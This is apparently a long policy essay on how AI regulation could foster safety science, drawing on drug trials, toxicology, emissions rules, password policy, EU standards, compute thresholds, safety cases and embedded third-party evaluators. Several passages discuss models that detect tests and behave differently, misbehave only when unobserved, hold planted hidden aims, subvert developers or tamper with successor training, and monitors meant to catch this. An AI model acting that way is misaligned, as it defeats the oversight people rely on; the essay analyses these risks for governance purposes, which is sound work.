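AI regulators can hire scientists if governments will pay for them. The FDA at first knew less than the researchers whose work it had to judge, and it learned by evaluating thousands of drugs with 180 outside reviewers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, so it has a similar chance to learn. US states will learn less if their officials mostly receive published frameworks and short incident reports.

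Counting the harm is much harder. CAST corrected a mistake that experts had believed for years, but only because 89 of the patients died. If an AI system irreversibly escaped human control, there would be no later group of people to protect with what was learned.

AI developers have one advantage over drug companies because they can run a model millions of times. If a model never fails in n independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so three million tests without a failure would put the rate below about one in a million. But this holds only if the tests are like real use, and a model that detects tests and behaves differently during them breaks that assumption, as Volkswagen's software did.

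Road tests worked for cars because the exhaust was itself the harm and came out on every journey. Monitoring AI models in ordinary use can likewise catch failures that happen often, such as successful jailbreaks or break-ins to other computers. But it may reveal nothing about a model that would misbehave only if it had a rare chance to get away with it. A regulator that used the common failures as a surrogate for the rare one could repeat the mistake made with heart drugs, when suppressing extra heartbeats was used as a surrogate for preventing deaths.

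A way to validate new methods seems more achievable. Toxicologists check a new test on chemicals whose effects they know, and AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking others to find it. A public centre could run such trials in several laboratories and publish the results, which might also help speed up the slow revision of AI standards. However, a planted fault may be a poor guide to one that arises naturally, just as rabbits were a poor guide to people in the case of the skin models.

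Public money matters most where no company stands to gain from a study's results. The manufacturers of encainide had little reason to pay for a trial that could end their sales. AI developers pay for much of the testing of their own models, and an independent researcher may need their permission and a great deal of computing power to test them.

AI resembles toxicology more than it resembles drug trials or pollution monitoring, and toxicology is also where the weakest tests lasted longest. Cancer can appear decades after exposure and has many causes, so regulators couldn't easily check whether the rodent tests protected anyone.

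### Whether the science would have come anyway

Most of the methods existed in some form before a rule required them.

| Method | Before the rule | What the rule changed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised drug trials | Leading researchers used them | Companies had to produce controlled evidence | Companies and NIH |
| Tests on cultured human skin | Companies and universities were developing them | Cosmetics makers faced a deadline | Companies and the European Commission |
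| Continuous chimney monitors | Some newer plants had them | Nearly all large coal-fired plants installed them | Power companies |
| Portable exhaust instruments | Engineers had early versions | Engine makers had to measure emissions on the road | Engine makers, after a settlement |

Medicine offers a partial test of what happens without a rule, because the 1962 law covered drugs but not surgery or most other treatments. In 1982 government scientists assessed 24 medical practices for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Randomised trial results existed for only two, and one of those was a treatment of merely historical interest. The sample probably exaggerates the lack of trial evidence, since officials tended to ask about practices that were new or in doubt.

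Randomised trials did spread in some fields that no rule covered. The National Eye Institute, founded in 1968, soon began a large randomised trial of laser treatment for eye damage caused by diabetes. The trial found that the treatment prevented almost half the blindness expected over the study period. By 1983 the institute supported more than 20 randomised trials, mainly because its director and a few others believed in them. Neurosurgeons were slower to adopt them. OTA's *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a search that found just 51 randomised trials related to neurosurgery in all the English-language literature up to 1981, half of them published since 1977.

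Even with the drug law in force, randomised trials made up only 5 percent of a sample of articles in general medical journals in 1976, up from none in 1946. The science would probably have developed without the law, but later and less evenly, and companies would have had less reason to apply it to their own products.

For AI, a law's timing may matter more than its wording. By 1962, Hill's trial was fourteen years old and the cancer institute had been supporting randomised trials for more than a decade, so experts could define "adequate and well-controlled". The 1938 law had also required "adequate tests", and for years companies responded with testimonials. A law now requiring adequate proof that a model has the aims its developers intended would be closer to the 1938 law, because researchers have no accepted way to supply that proof. A legal requirement might work better for simpler failures,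 such as jailbreaks, where a good method exists and many developers may not yet use it.

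## What happens when early test methods are written into standards

The FDA's rules described what made a drug trial trustworthy, so researchers could improve their trial designs without breaking the rules. A regulator can instead name a particular test. This makes compliance easier to audit, but the test is hard to replace once companies and auditors depend on it. In Europe, committees of technical experts largely decide which approach to take.

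### How a voluntary test becomes hard to avoid

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set broad requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act borrows this approach, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. The European Commission asks a standards organisation for a standard, and a committee drafts it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

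From then on, a company that follows the standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

Suppose a standard specifies testing an image classifier on 1,000 altered photographs. One company runs that test and passes. A second company uses a newer test, finds more failures and fixes them, but must then persuade the authorities that its method satisfies the law. It has broken no rule, because standards are voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out. But it has taken on more legal risk and paperwork to make a safer product, so many companies would just run the old test.

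The European Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, but it told the EU's Ombudsman in 2026 that it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. A researcher who discovers that a test in the standard has stopped working must persuade one of them to act, or wait for the standards committee to revise it.

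### Europe's late standards

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that has since been updated.

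In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This saves time, but the first version can gain legal force with known faults.

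Even so, the draft cybersecurity standard didn't reach consultation until 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). In July, EU lawmakers postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and set August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

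The committee's first standard for the Act, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company manages quality, including governance and documentation, so it is a management-based rule and doesn't fix a particular test method.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, listed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and logging as unfinished in July. In October the quality standard was still the only one with legal effect. The drafts also include evaluation methods for computer vision, where an outdated test could more easily stay in the standard.

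None of these standards is aimed at the most capable general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any that were. So there is no known case yet of a European standard locking in a bad test of catastrophic risk. The high-risk standards do give some idea of how slowly the same procedure might work for such tests.

Writing tests into standards also raises the question of who chooses them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee developing EU standards for AI. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which makes the complaint hard to check. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU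 standards for AI*, 2026). A company with staff on a committee has an obvious reason to propose the tests it already runs, though it may also know better than anyone else whether they work.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The EU's Code of Practice, which does cover the most capable models, instead calls for state-of-the-art evaluations without listing them. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. One recital adds that if a developer achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means, others should consider adopting them.

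The developer first chooses its test methods, and no committee publishes an official list of adequate tests. The developer defends its choice in its report to the AI Office, which can disagree, demand more information or test the model itself. If the dispute ends in a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine.

This freedom leaves developers with less certainty. Lawmakers confirmed in the July regulation that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on an approved code to show that they comply. A cautious company may therefore repeat whatever the AI Office accepted last time. If enough companies did that, an old test could become the norm without anyone writing it into a standard. The AI Office could discourage this by saying publicly when it thinks a method has become too weak.

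### Six years for a standard, thirteen months for a test

European standards with legal effect took an average of 6.1 years to appear in the Official Journal, counted from the start of work on the Commission's request, according to 2024 figures in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request. Drafting took 3.1 years for a purely European standard and 4.4 years for one based on international work. The final steps took another 1.2 years.

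CEN and CENELEC published the breakdown to rebut a claim that standards take eight years and to show that the Commission causes much of the delay. By their own figures, drafting still takes 2.6 years for European standards that need no Commission checks. The quality management standard took about three years and five months from the request, which is quick by comparison.

Some well-known AI benchmarks have had much shorter lives.

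| Benchmark | Published | Early result | Later result | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | May 2019 | About 71, against a human score of 90 | Above the human score, January 2021 | 20 months |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | GPT-3, 44% | GPT-4, 86%, March 2023 | 30 months |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | November 2023 | GPT-4, 39% | OpenAI's o3, 88% on the hardest subset, December 2024 | 13 months |

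If the Commission had started work on a standard built around GPQA when the test came out, the standard would, on the average timetable, have taken legal effect around the end of 2029, about five years after the test stopped being able to separate the leading models. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms intended to cut the average from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years would still be too slow for any test in the table.

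These benchmarks are famous partly because models saturated them so quickly, which makes them a poor guide to the typical speed. Akhtar and colleagues' broader sample is a better guide, and in it more than half of the benchmarks under two years old were not yet highly saturated. Even a saturated test can serve as a minimum requirement that keeps weak models out of use.

Tests of dangerous abilities become a problem when they saturate, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic found this with its quick tests of biological knowledge. If a standard still required such a test, developers would have to document the result for each new model but would learn very little from it.

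Revising a standard also takes time. CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years, and a revised version doesn't carry the presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Until then, companies get that presumption by following the old version.

### Changing passwords every 90 days

Passwords show how long a security rule can outlast the evidence for it. In 1985 the US Defense Department published a guideline with a simple formula for the chance that someone guesses a password during its lifetime:

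chance = lifetime × guesses per day / number of possible passwords

Suppose there are a million equally likely passwords and an attacker can try 1,000 a day. Changing the password every 90 days reduces the chance that the attacker guesses it within 360 days from 36 percent to about 31 percent. The chance in a single 90-day period is 9 percent, a quarter of the 360-day figure for an unchanged password, but the attacker gets a fresh 9 percent chance after each change. Over four periods, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31 percent.

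Even this small benefit exists only if each new password is random. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. People tended to make small changes to their previous password, such as raising a number by one. An attacker who knew an earlier password could guess the next one for 17 percent of the accounts in fewer than five tries.

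In 2017, the standards agency NIST advised against routine password changes, and in 2025 it told organisations following its guidelines not to require them at all. Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's 2003 password advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it. He had wanted to base it on data about real passwords, but found very little and relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. AI regulators who choose tests now would also have little data to base them on.

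Other rulebooks were slower to change. The payment card standard still required password changes every 90 days, so a shop that followed NIST's advice in 2018 could have failed its card assessment for doing so. The standard's 2022 version let companies continuously assess the risk of each login instead, but kept the 90-day rule for other accounts protected only by a password. Shops could use the previous version until March 2024.

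The card council's position has some merit. An expiry date eventually locks out a thief who has been using a stolen password unnoticed, provided the thief can't guess the next one. This matters more when there is no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. The rule also survived because it is easy to audit. An assessor can look up an expiry setting in seconds, but judging whether a company would notice a stolen password takes much longer.

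The password rule wasted some time at most companies and led to weaker passwords. It is a fairly mild case of ossification, since toxicology's outdated animal tests lasted even longer and did far more harm. It is useful evidence because the dates are clear and because the rule persisted after both researchers and the government's own experts had turned against it.

### A fixed number for training compute

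AI laws already contain one early measure that may age badly, the threshold for training computation (10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California). For most language models, a rough estimate of the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens puts it just above the European threshold.

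Critics object that computing power is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using one sixty-fourth of the computation, and stay far below the threshold. Developers can also raise a model's performance with little extra training computation, by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it reason for longer in use. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changeable for a fixed threshold.

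Critics also complain that the threshold covers too many models. Only a few models had passed 10²⁵ when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30.

No single number can resolve both complaints, because it would have to be lowered to cover small models that have become dangerous and raised to exempt large models that have become ordinary.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the alternatives are worse as a first filter. A developer can estimate training computation before there is a model to test. The developer can't improve the figure by training the model to do well on tests, and the model can't change it by recognising a test. Because large amounts of computation are expensive, the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes a similar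 case, but argues that a threshold should only trigger closer examination and shouldn't determine which safeguards a model needs.

The EU's law is fairly close to that advice. A company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can also amend the threshold without a new law. In California, a state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

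It makes sense to keep the thresholds as a filter for now, as long as officials use their powers to examine models below them and exempt ordinary models above them. The thresholds determine which developers must do compliance work, and this harms research less than prescribing how they must test. An outdated threshold wastes staff time on the wrong models, but developers can still use the best available tests on them.

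### What early standards are good for

Without shared methods, test results can be almost impossible to compare. Suppose two developers test identical models that have a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. The first allows one attempt and reports a success rate of 20 percent. The second allows ten independent attempts, counts any success, and reports 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reader might wrongly conclude that the second model is far more dangerous. A standard could fix this by requiring developers to report both figures, or at least the number of attempts.

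Standards can also set a minimum for developers that do little testing, and Kwon and Johnson's hospital study suggests that required work helps most in such cases. A good standard would let a company with a strong safety team use a better test instead without losing legal protection.

A common format would also help smaller evaluators. If four testing groups each had to adapt their software to five developers' systems, they would need 20 connections. With a common format, each group and each developer would adapt once, for a total of nine. The UK's AI Security Institute released a free testing framework called Inspect in 2024, which lets groups share and rerun tests instead of building everything themselves. Governments can get some of this benefit by publishing good software, without a legal mandate.

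The European delay is evidence that missing standards also add to compliance work. In the July regulation, lawmakers gave late standards as one reason that compliance had been "heavier than expected". A company that doesn't know what will satisfy a law may pay lawyers to guess and then, to be safe, produce more documents than it needs. The lawmakers were justifying a postponement that many companies wanted, and they gave no figures for staff time. Still, critics who worry about compliance work have a reason to want *some* standards sooner.

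A rushed standard may have to be redone, however. International bodies published a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The European Commission decided that the standard's aims and definitions didn't match the AI Act's and asked for a European one, which became EN 18286. A company that had reorganised itself around the first standard may now have to repeat part of that work.

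### Standardising the report and leaving the test open

Several proposals specify how evaluators should carry out and report a test but let them choose which one, so that results can be compared without requiring particular tests. STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this for tests of chemical and biological dangers. A developer reports which threat the test concerns, how it built and scored the test, how it drew out the model's abilities, how well people do on the same questions, and what it concluded. NIST's 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing likewise focuses on how to plan, carry out and document an evaluation.

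Medicine has had a reporting standard for randomised trials since 1996. The checklist, called CONSORT, covers details such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many dropped out, but not which treatments or outcomes to study. Its editors have revised it three times. A 2012 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that didn't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. Some of the difference may be because better journals were more likely to endorse the checklist. The benefit is probably real but modest, and many trials in both groups still left out important details.

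The same approach would address the gaps that Wan and colleagues found in AI developers' reports. A reporting standard could require developers to describe a test in enough detail for others to repeat it, state how much it overlaps with the training data, and disclose any evidence that the model recognised it. These requirements would remain useful when the test changed.

Free choice of tests allows cherry-picking, which Desai and colleagues' results show is easy. A regulator could require everyone to run a few common tests alongside their own, and keep the list of common tests outside the standard so that officials can replace one within weeks. Giving each test an expiry date would help ensure that they do.

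Procedures can go out of date too. A rule requiring ten attempts at every task suits short questions, but it would be very expensive for an agent that works for several days on each attempt. A reporting standard could instead have the developer justify the number it chose, which takes more thought from both the developer and the auditor. But for a researcher with a new way to test whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching, justifying the new test is still much less work than asking a committee to replace the old one.

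## Rules meant to reward progress on unsolved safety problems

A reporting standard makes it easier for a researcher to use a new test, but it gives a company no reason to pay that researcher. Governments have tried before to get companies to work on unsolved problems, in areas such as car exhaust, vaccines and industrial chemicals. Some of their methods could carry over to AI, and in 2026 AI companies began trying one of them, which is to give outside evaluators deep access.

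### A target nobody can meet yet

Technology-forcing rules set a target that no product on sale can meet and a date by which new products must meet it. The 1970 Clean Air Act required American carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. Carmakers could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold above the limits, well over the price of most cars.

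The carmakers said they couldn't do it in time and asked for the one-year extension the law allowed. The EPA refused in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back, reasoning that a wrong refusal could do more damage than a wrong extension, since it might shut down much of the industry. In 1973 the EPA granted the extension, but it set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. After further extensions, new cars had to meet the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977, and the original figure didn't apply until the 1990s.

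So the rule worked, but years late. It also drew in companies from outside Detroit. Corning, a glassmaker, developed a ceramic honeycomb for the converter, and Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter. The EPA didn't have to foresee either solution, because it could measure tailpipe emissions.

AI researchers have a rough equivalent of the tailpipe measurement for one problem, detecting a model's hidden aims. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A law could require that, from 2030, before a developer releases a more capable model, independent teams find nine out of ten aims planted in copies of it.

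A threat to refuse a developer's next model might be more believable than the one against the carmakers, because the developer's current models would stay on the market. Refusing to certify the 1975 cars would have left dealers with no new cars to sell. But developers could still plead for extensions, and they could learn which kinds of aims the examiners tend to plant.

### Requiring a plan

Fourteen American states took a looser approach to toxic chemicals. They required factories to study how they used the chemicals and write a plan for reducing them, but often didn't require them to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear examined about 31,000 plants and found that those under a planning rule cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than plants elsewhere, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years.

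Perhaps managers found cheap improvements once the rules made them look, and then ran out. The factories estimated their own releases, and the states that passed these rules may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. The result is still the best evidence that a management-based rule can do more than produce paperwork. But managers could see whether a plan was working because the factories already had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released, while a developer planning research on its models' aims has no comparable measure.

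The AI laws in California and New York already require safety plans. A similar rule could require a developer to name the unsolved problems its models' safety depends on, describe its research on each, and publish the results, including failures. Anthropic's voluntary Roadmap does some of this. A company could game such a rule by listing research it was already doing and choosing goals it was sure to reach. Rivals would still learn from the failures it published, which they can rarely do now.

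### Making the developer prove it

Under a safety case rule, the developer has to convince a regulator that its model is safe enough, and uncertainty about the model's safety counts against the developer. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the possible arguments into four types. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

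The first argument stops working as models improve. A developer then has to show either that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them, or that the model would not try to. Nobody can yet show the latter convincingly, so a strict regulator would give companies a commercial reason to fund the research that critics fear losing.

OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for the training of its models, and an outside group, Apollo Research, is now examining four related claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it inside the company, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. If the chances of error are independent, an assessor who is 95 percent sure of each claim should be only about 81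 percent sure of an argument that needs all four (0.95⁴). A developer that wants to raise that figure has to work on its weakest claim, which is probably also the least understood.

If nobody can meet the burden of proof, the regulator must either block every new model or start accepting weak arguments, and developers will press hard for the second. Anthropic's staff felt similar pressure within the company under its old policy. A developer can also bury a weak argument in a long document, as happened with the Nimrod, unless the reader has the time and expertise to find it.

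### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who sees only the finished model can't judge most of these arguments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Some of the past year's break-ins by AI agents happened much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught them.

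Early in 2026, METR tried a month-long exercise with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had "employee-like access". METR accepted no payment, and the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

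The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but there is no agreed way to measure this. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This work was as much measurement research as auditing, and outsiders could hardly have done it.

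METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain and described it as plausible that the company had passed that factor. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A small team with access had found a possible case of biased judgement, in which the public wording was more reassuring than the private evidence.

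The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially. METR had at least secured the right to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered.

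### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

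The fourth group, the nonprofit lab Transluce, has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

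Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo says its project may be unable to answer its main questions because OpenAI narrowed the scope, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

A company could exploit an arrangement like this by choosing what the evaluators see, or by promising them better access on a second visit. Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027, and any evaluator expecting a second assessment has some reason to be lenient in the first. The right to publish a list of refusals is a decent safeguard, as long as someone reads the list and acts on it.

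### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels that show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

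Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and pilots. A regulator could combine the levels with technology forcing by requiring the third by a certain year. This would create a market for new ways to verify what a developer has done. But the levels grade the auditor's knowledge, so a company could pass a very thorough audit of a safety plan that doesn't solve the problem.

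### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts could become the first state to require outsiders to judge the danger of the models themselves. The state Senate passed the provision in July as part of an economic development bill. The text of an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would also require an independent evaluator to assess each kind of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and say whether it disagrees with the developer's own risk report.

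Two further clauses address evaluators' incentives. If the state provides the money, the attorney general would arrange pooled funding so that evaluators don't have to depend on fees from the companies they judge. The attorney general could also rate evaluators, partly on their record of finding real risks. The payment card scanners, by contrast, had a reason to be lenient. Ratings could also go wrong if evaluators exaggerated minor flaws to build up a record.

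The Massachusetts evaluations would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI objects that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people, though the amendment doesn't require a release to wait for an evaluation. One of OpenAI's policy staff compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Anthropic supports the proposal, but Google objects that nobody has set testing standards, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*.

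Google has a point, and the supply of evaluators is a related problem. METR's assessment of one subject took about 27 person-weeks. If evaluators spent that long on each of three kinds of risk, three times a year, each developer would need five or six full-time evaluators, and six developers would need more than thirty. Repeat evaluations should go faster. But many of these people would otherwise be doing safety research, so the proposal would increase the total amount of research only if much of the evaluation work was itself research, as METR's was.

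The provision might not become law. The House version of the bill has no AI rules, and the bill fails unless negotiators agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Tests that expire or stay secret

A regulator can also make a required test lapse unless someone shows that it still works. Gasser and colleagues list warning signs, such as scores that suddenly bunch together at the top, or that rise while results in real use don't. They want a body whose main job is to evaluate the tests. They cite the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed its checks because the checking instrument was set up wrongly and nobody had made an effective independent check. Brundage and colleagues would apply the same principle to audits, so that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

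Secret test questions can remain useful even when people are scored on them repeatedly. In contests on the website Kaggle, people build programs to make predictions from data. They can check their scores repeatedly against one hidden set of answers, but a second hidden set, used once, decides the winner. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than a hundred contests and found little sign that entrants had merely tuned their programs to the first set.

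That result shows that secrecy can prevent inflated scores, but not that the scores measure the right thing. AI companies also have an advantage over Kaggle's entrants, because they can record the questions that evaluators send to a model running on the companies' own computers. Evaluators therefore have to replace questions after use or run the model on machines the companies can't monitor.

Expiry dates on required safety tests create a need for new tests, and developing them is useful research if there is money for it. Without money, the regulator will probably renew the old test as a formality.

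### Paying for the research directly

Every design so far would change how a company spends its own money. A government can instead pay for research itself, and it can recover the cost from the industry. Massachusetts has done this with toxic chemicals since 1989. Companies that use large amounts pay a yearly fee, part of which supports an institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell that looks for safer substitutes. An AI levy could fund safety research in the same way. New York is setting up a state-backed centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems, develop safety techniques and train researchers, as Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) describes.

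The supply of researchers grows slowly, even when funding rises. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the American government's research spending therefore went into higher pay for scientists and engineers who were already working. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research funding might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for private companies, which then do less of it. A levy would do more good if some of it paid for training new researchers.

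Lawmakers could instead require developers to spend a set share of their own budgets on safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety and ethics. Current practice is far from that. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. In 2023 OpenAI voluntarily promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. A legal requirement would be harder to ignore, but a company could easily evade it by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research.

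Prizes pay only for success. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, built a watch that erred by only about ten miles on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, well within the limit. The sea trial let him show that his solution worked even though the judges had not wanted it. They doubted that others could copy the watch and made him wait years for most of the money.

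Advance purchase commitments are prizes for something that people will also need in quantity. Five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries. A qualifying vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious cases in the target region. Makers received $7 a dose at first and agreed to keep supplying poor countries afterward for no more than $3.50 a dose. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three vaccines had qualified, more than 150 million children had received one, and the vaccines had saved about 700,000 lives. Vaccination rates in poor countries caught up with those in the rest of the world almost five years faster than they did for rotavirus, whose vaccine had no such commitment.

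Two of the three vaccines were already close to approval when the scheme began, though, so it mainly persuaded companies to build factories. It is weak evidence that a promise to buy something can get it invented. For AI, a government could promise to buy a tool that finds deliberately planted aims in models it hasn't seen before, with new aims planted for each trial. The government couldn't write a similar contract for a model that has the right aims, because it has no way to check whether a model has them.

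### Making developers pay for harm

Liability does not require regulators to set a target in advance. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it by any means, including ones no regulator has thought of. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in a 1993 study of American manufacturers. At moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more product research, and at the average firm they raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 percent. At very high levels the effect reversed, apparently because firms gave up on risky products.

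Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, and society would gain from spending up to that much to prevent it. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

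The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the example, if such an accident is ten times as likely as the catastrophe, $80 billion in punitive damages would add $800 million to the developer's expected loss and close the gap. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, so Weil's proposal might need new legislation. A jury would also have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

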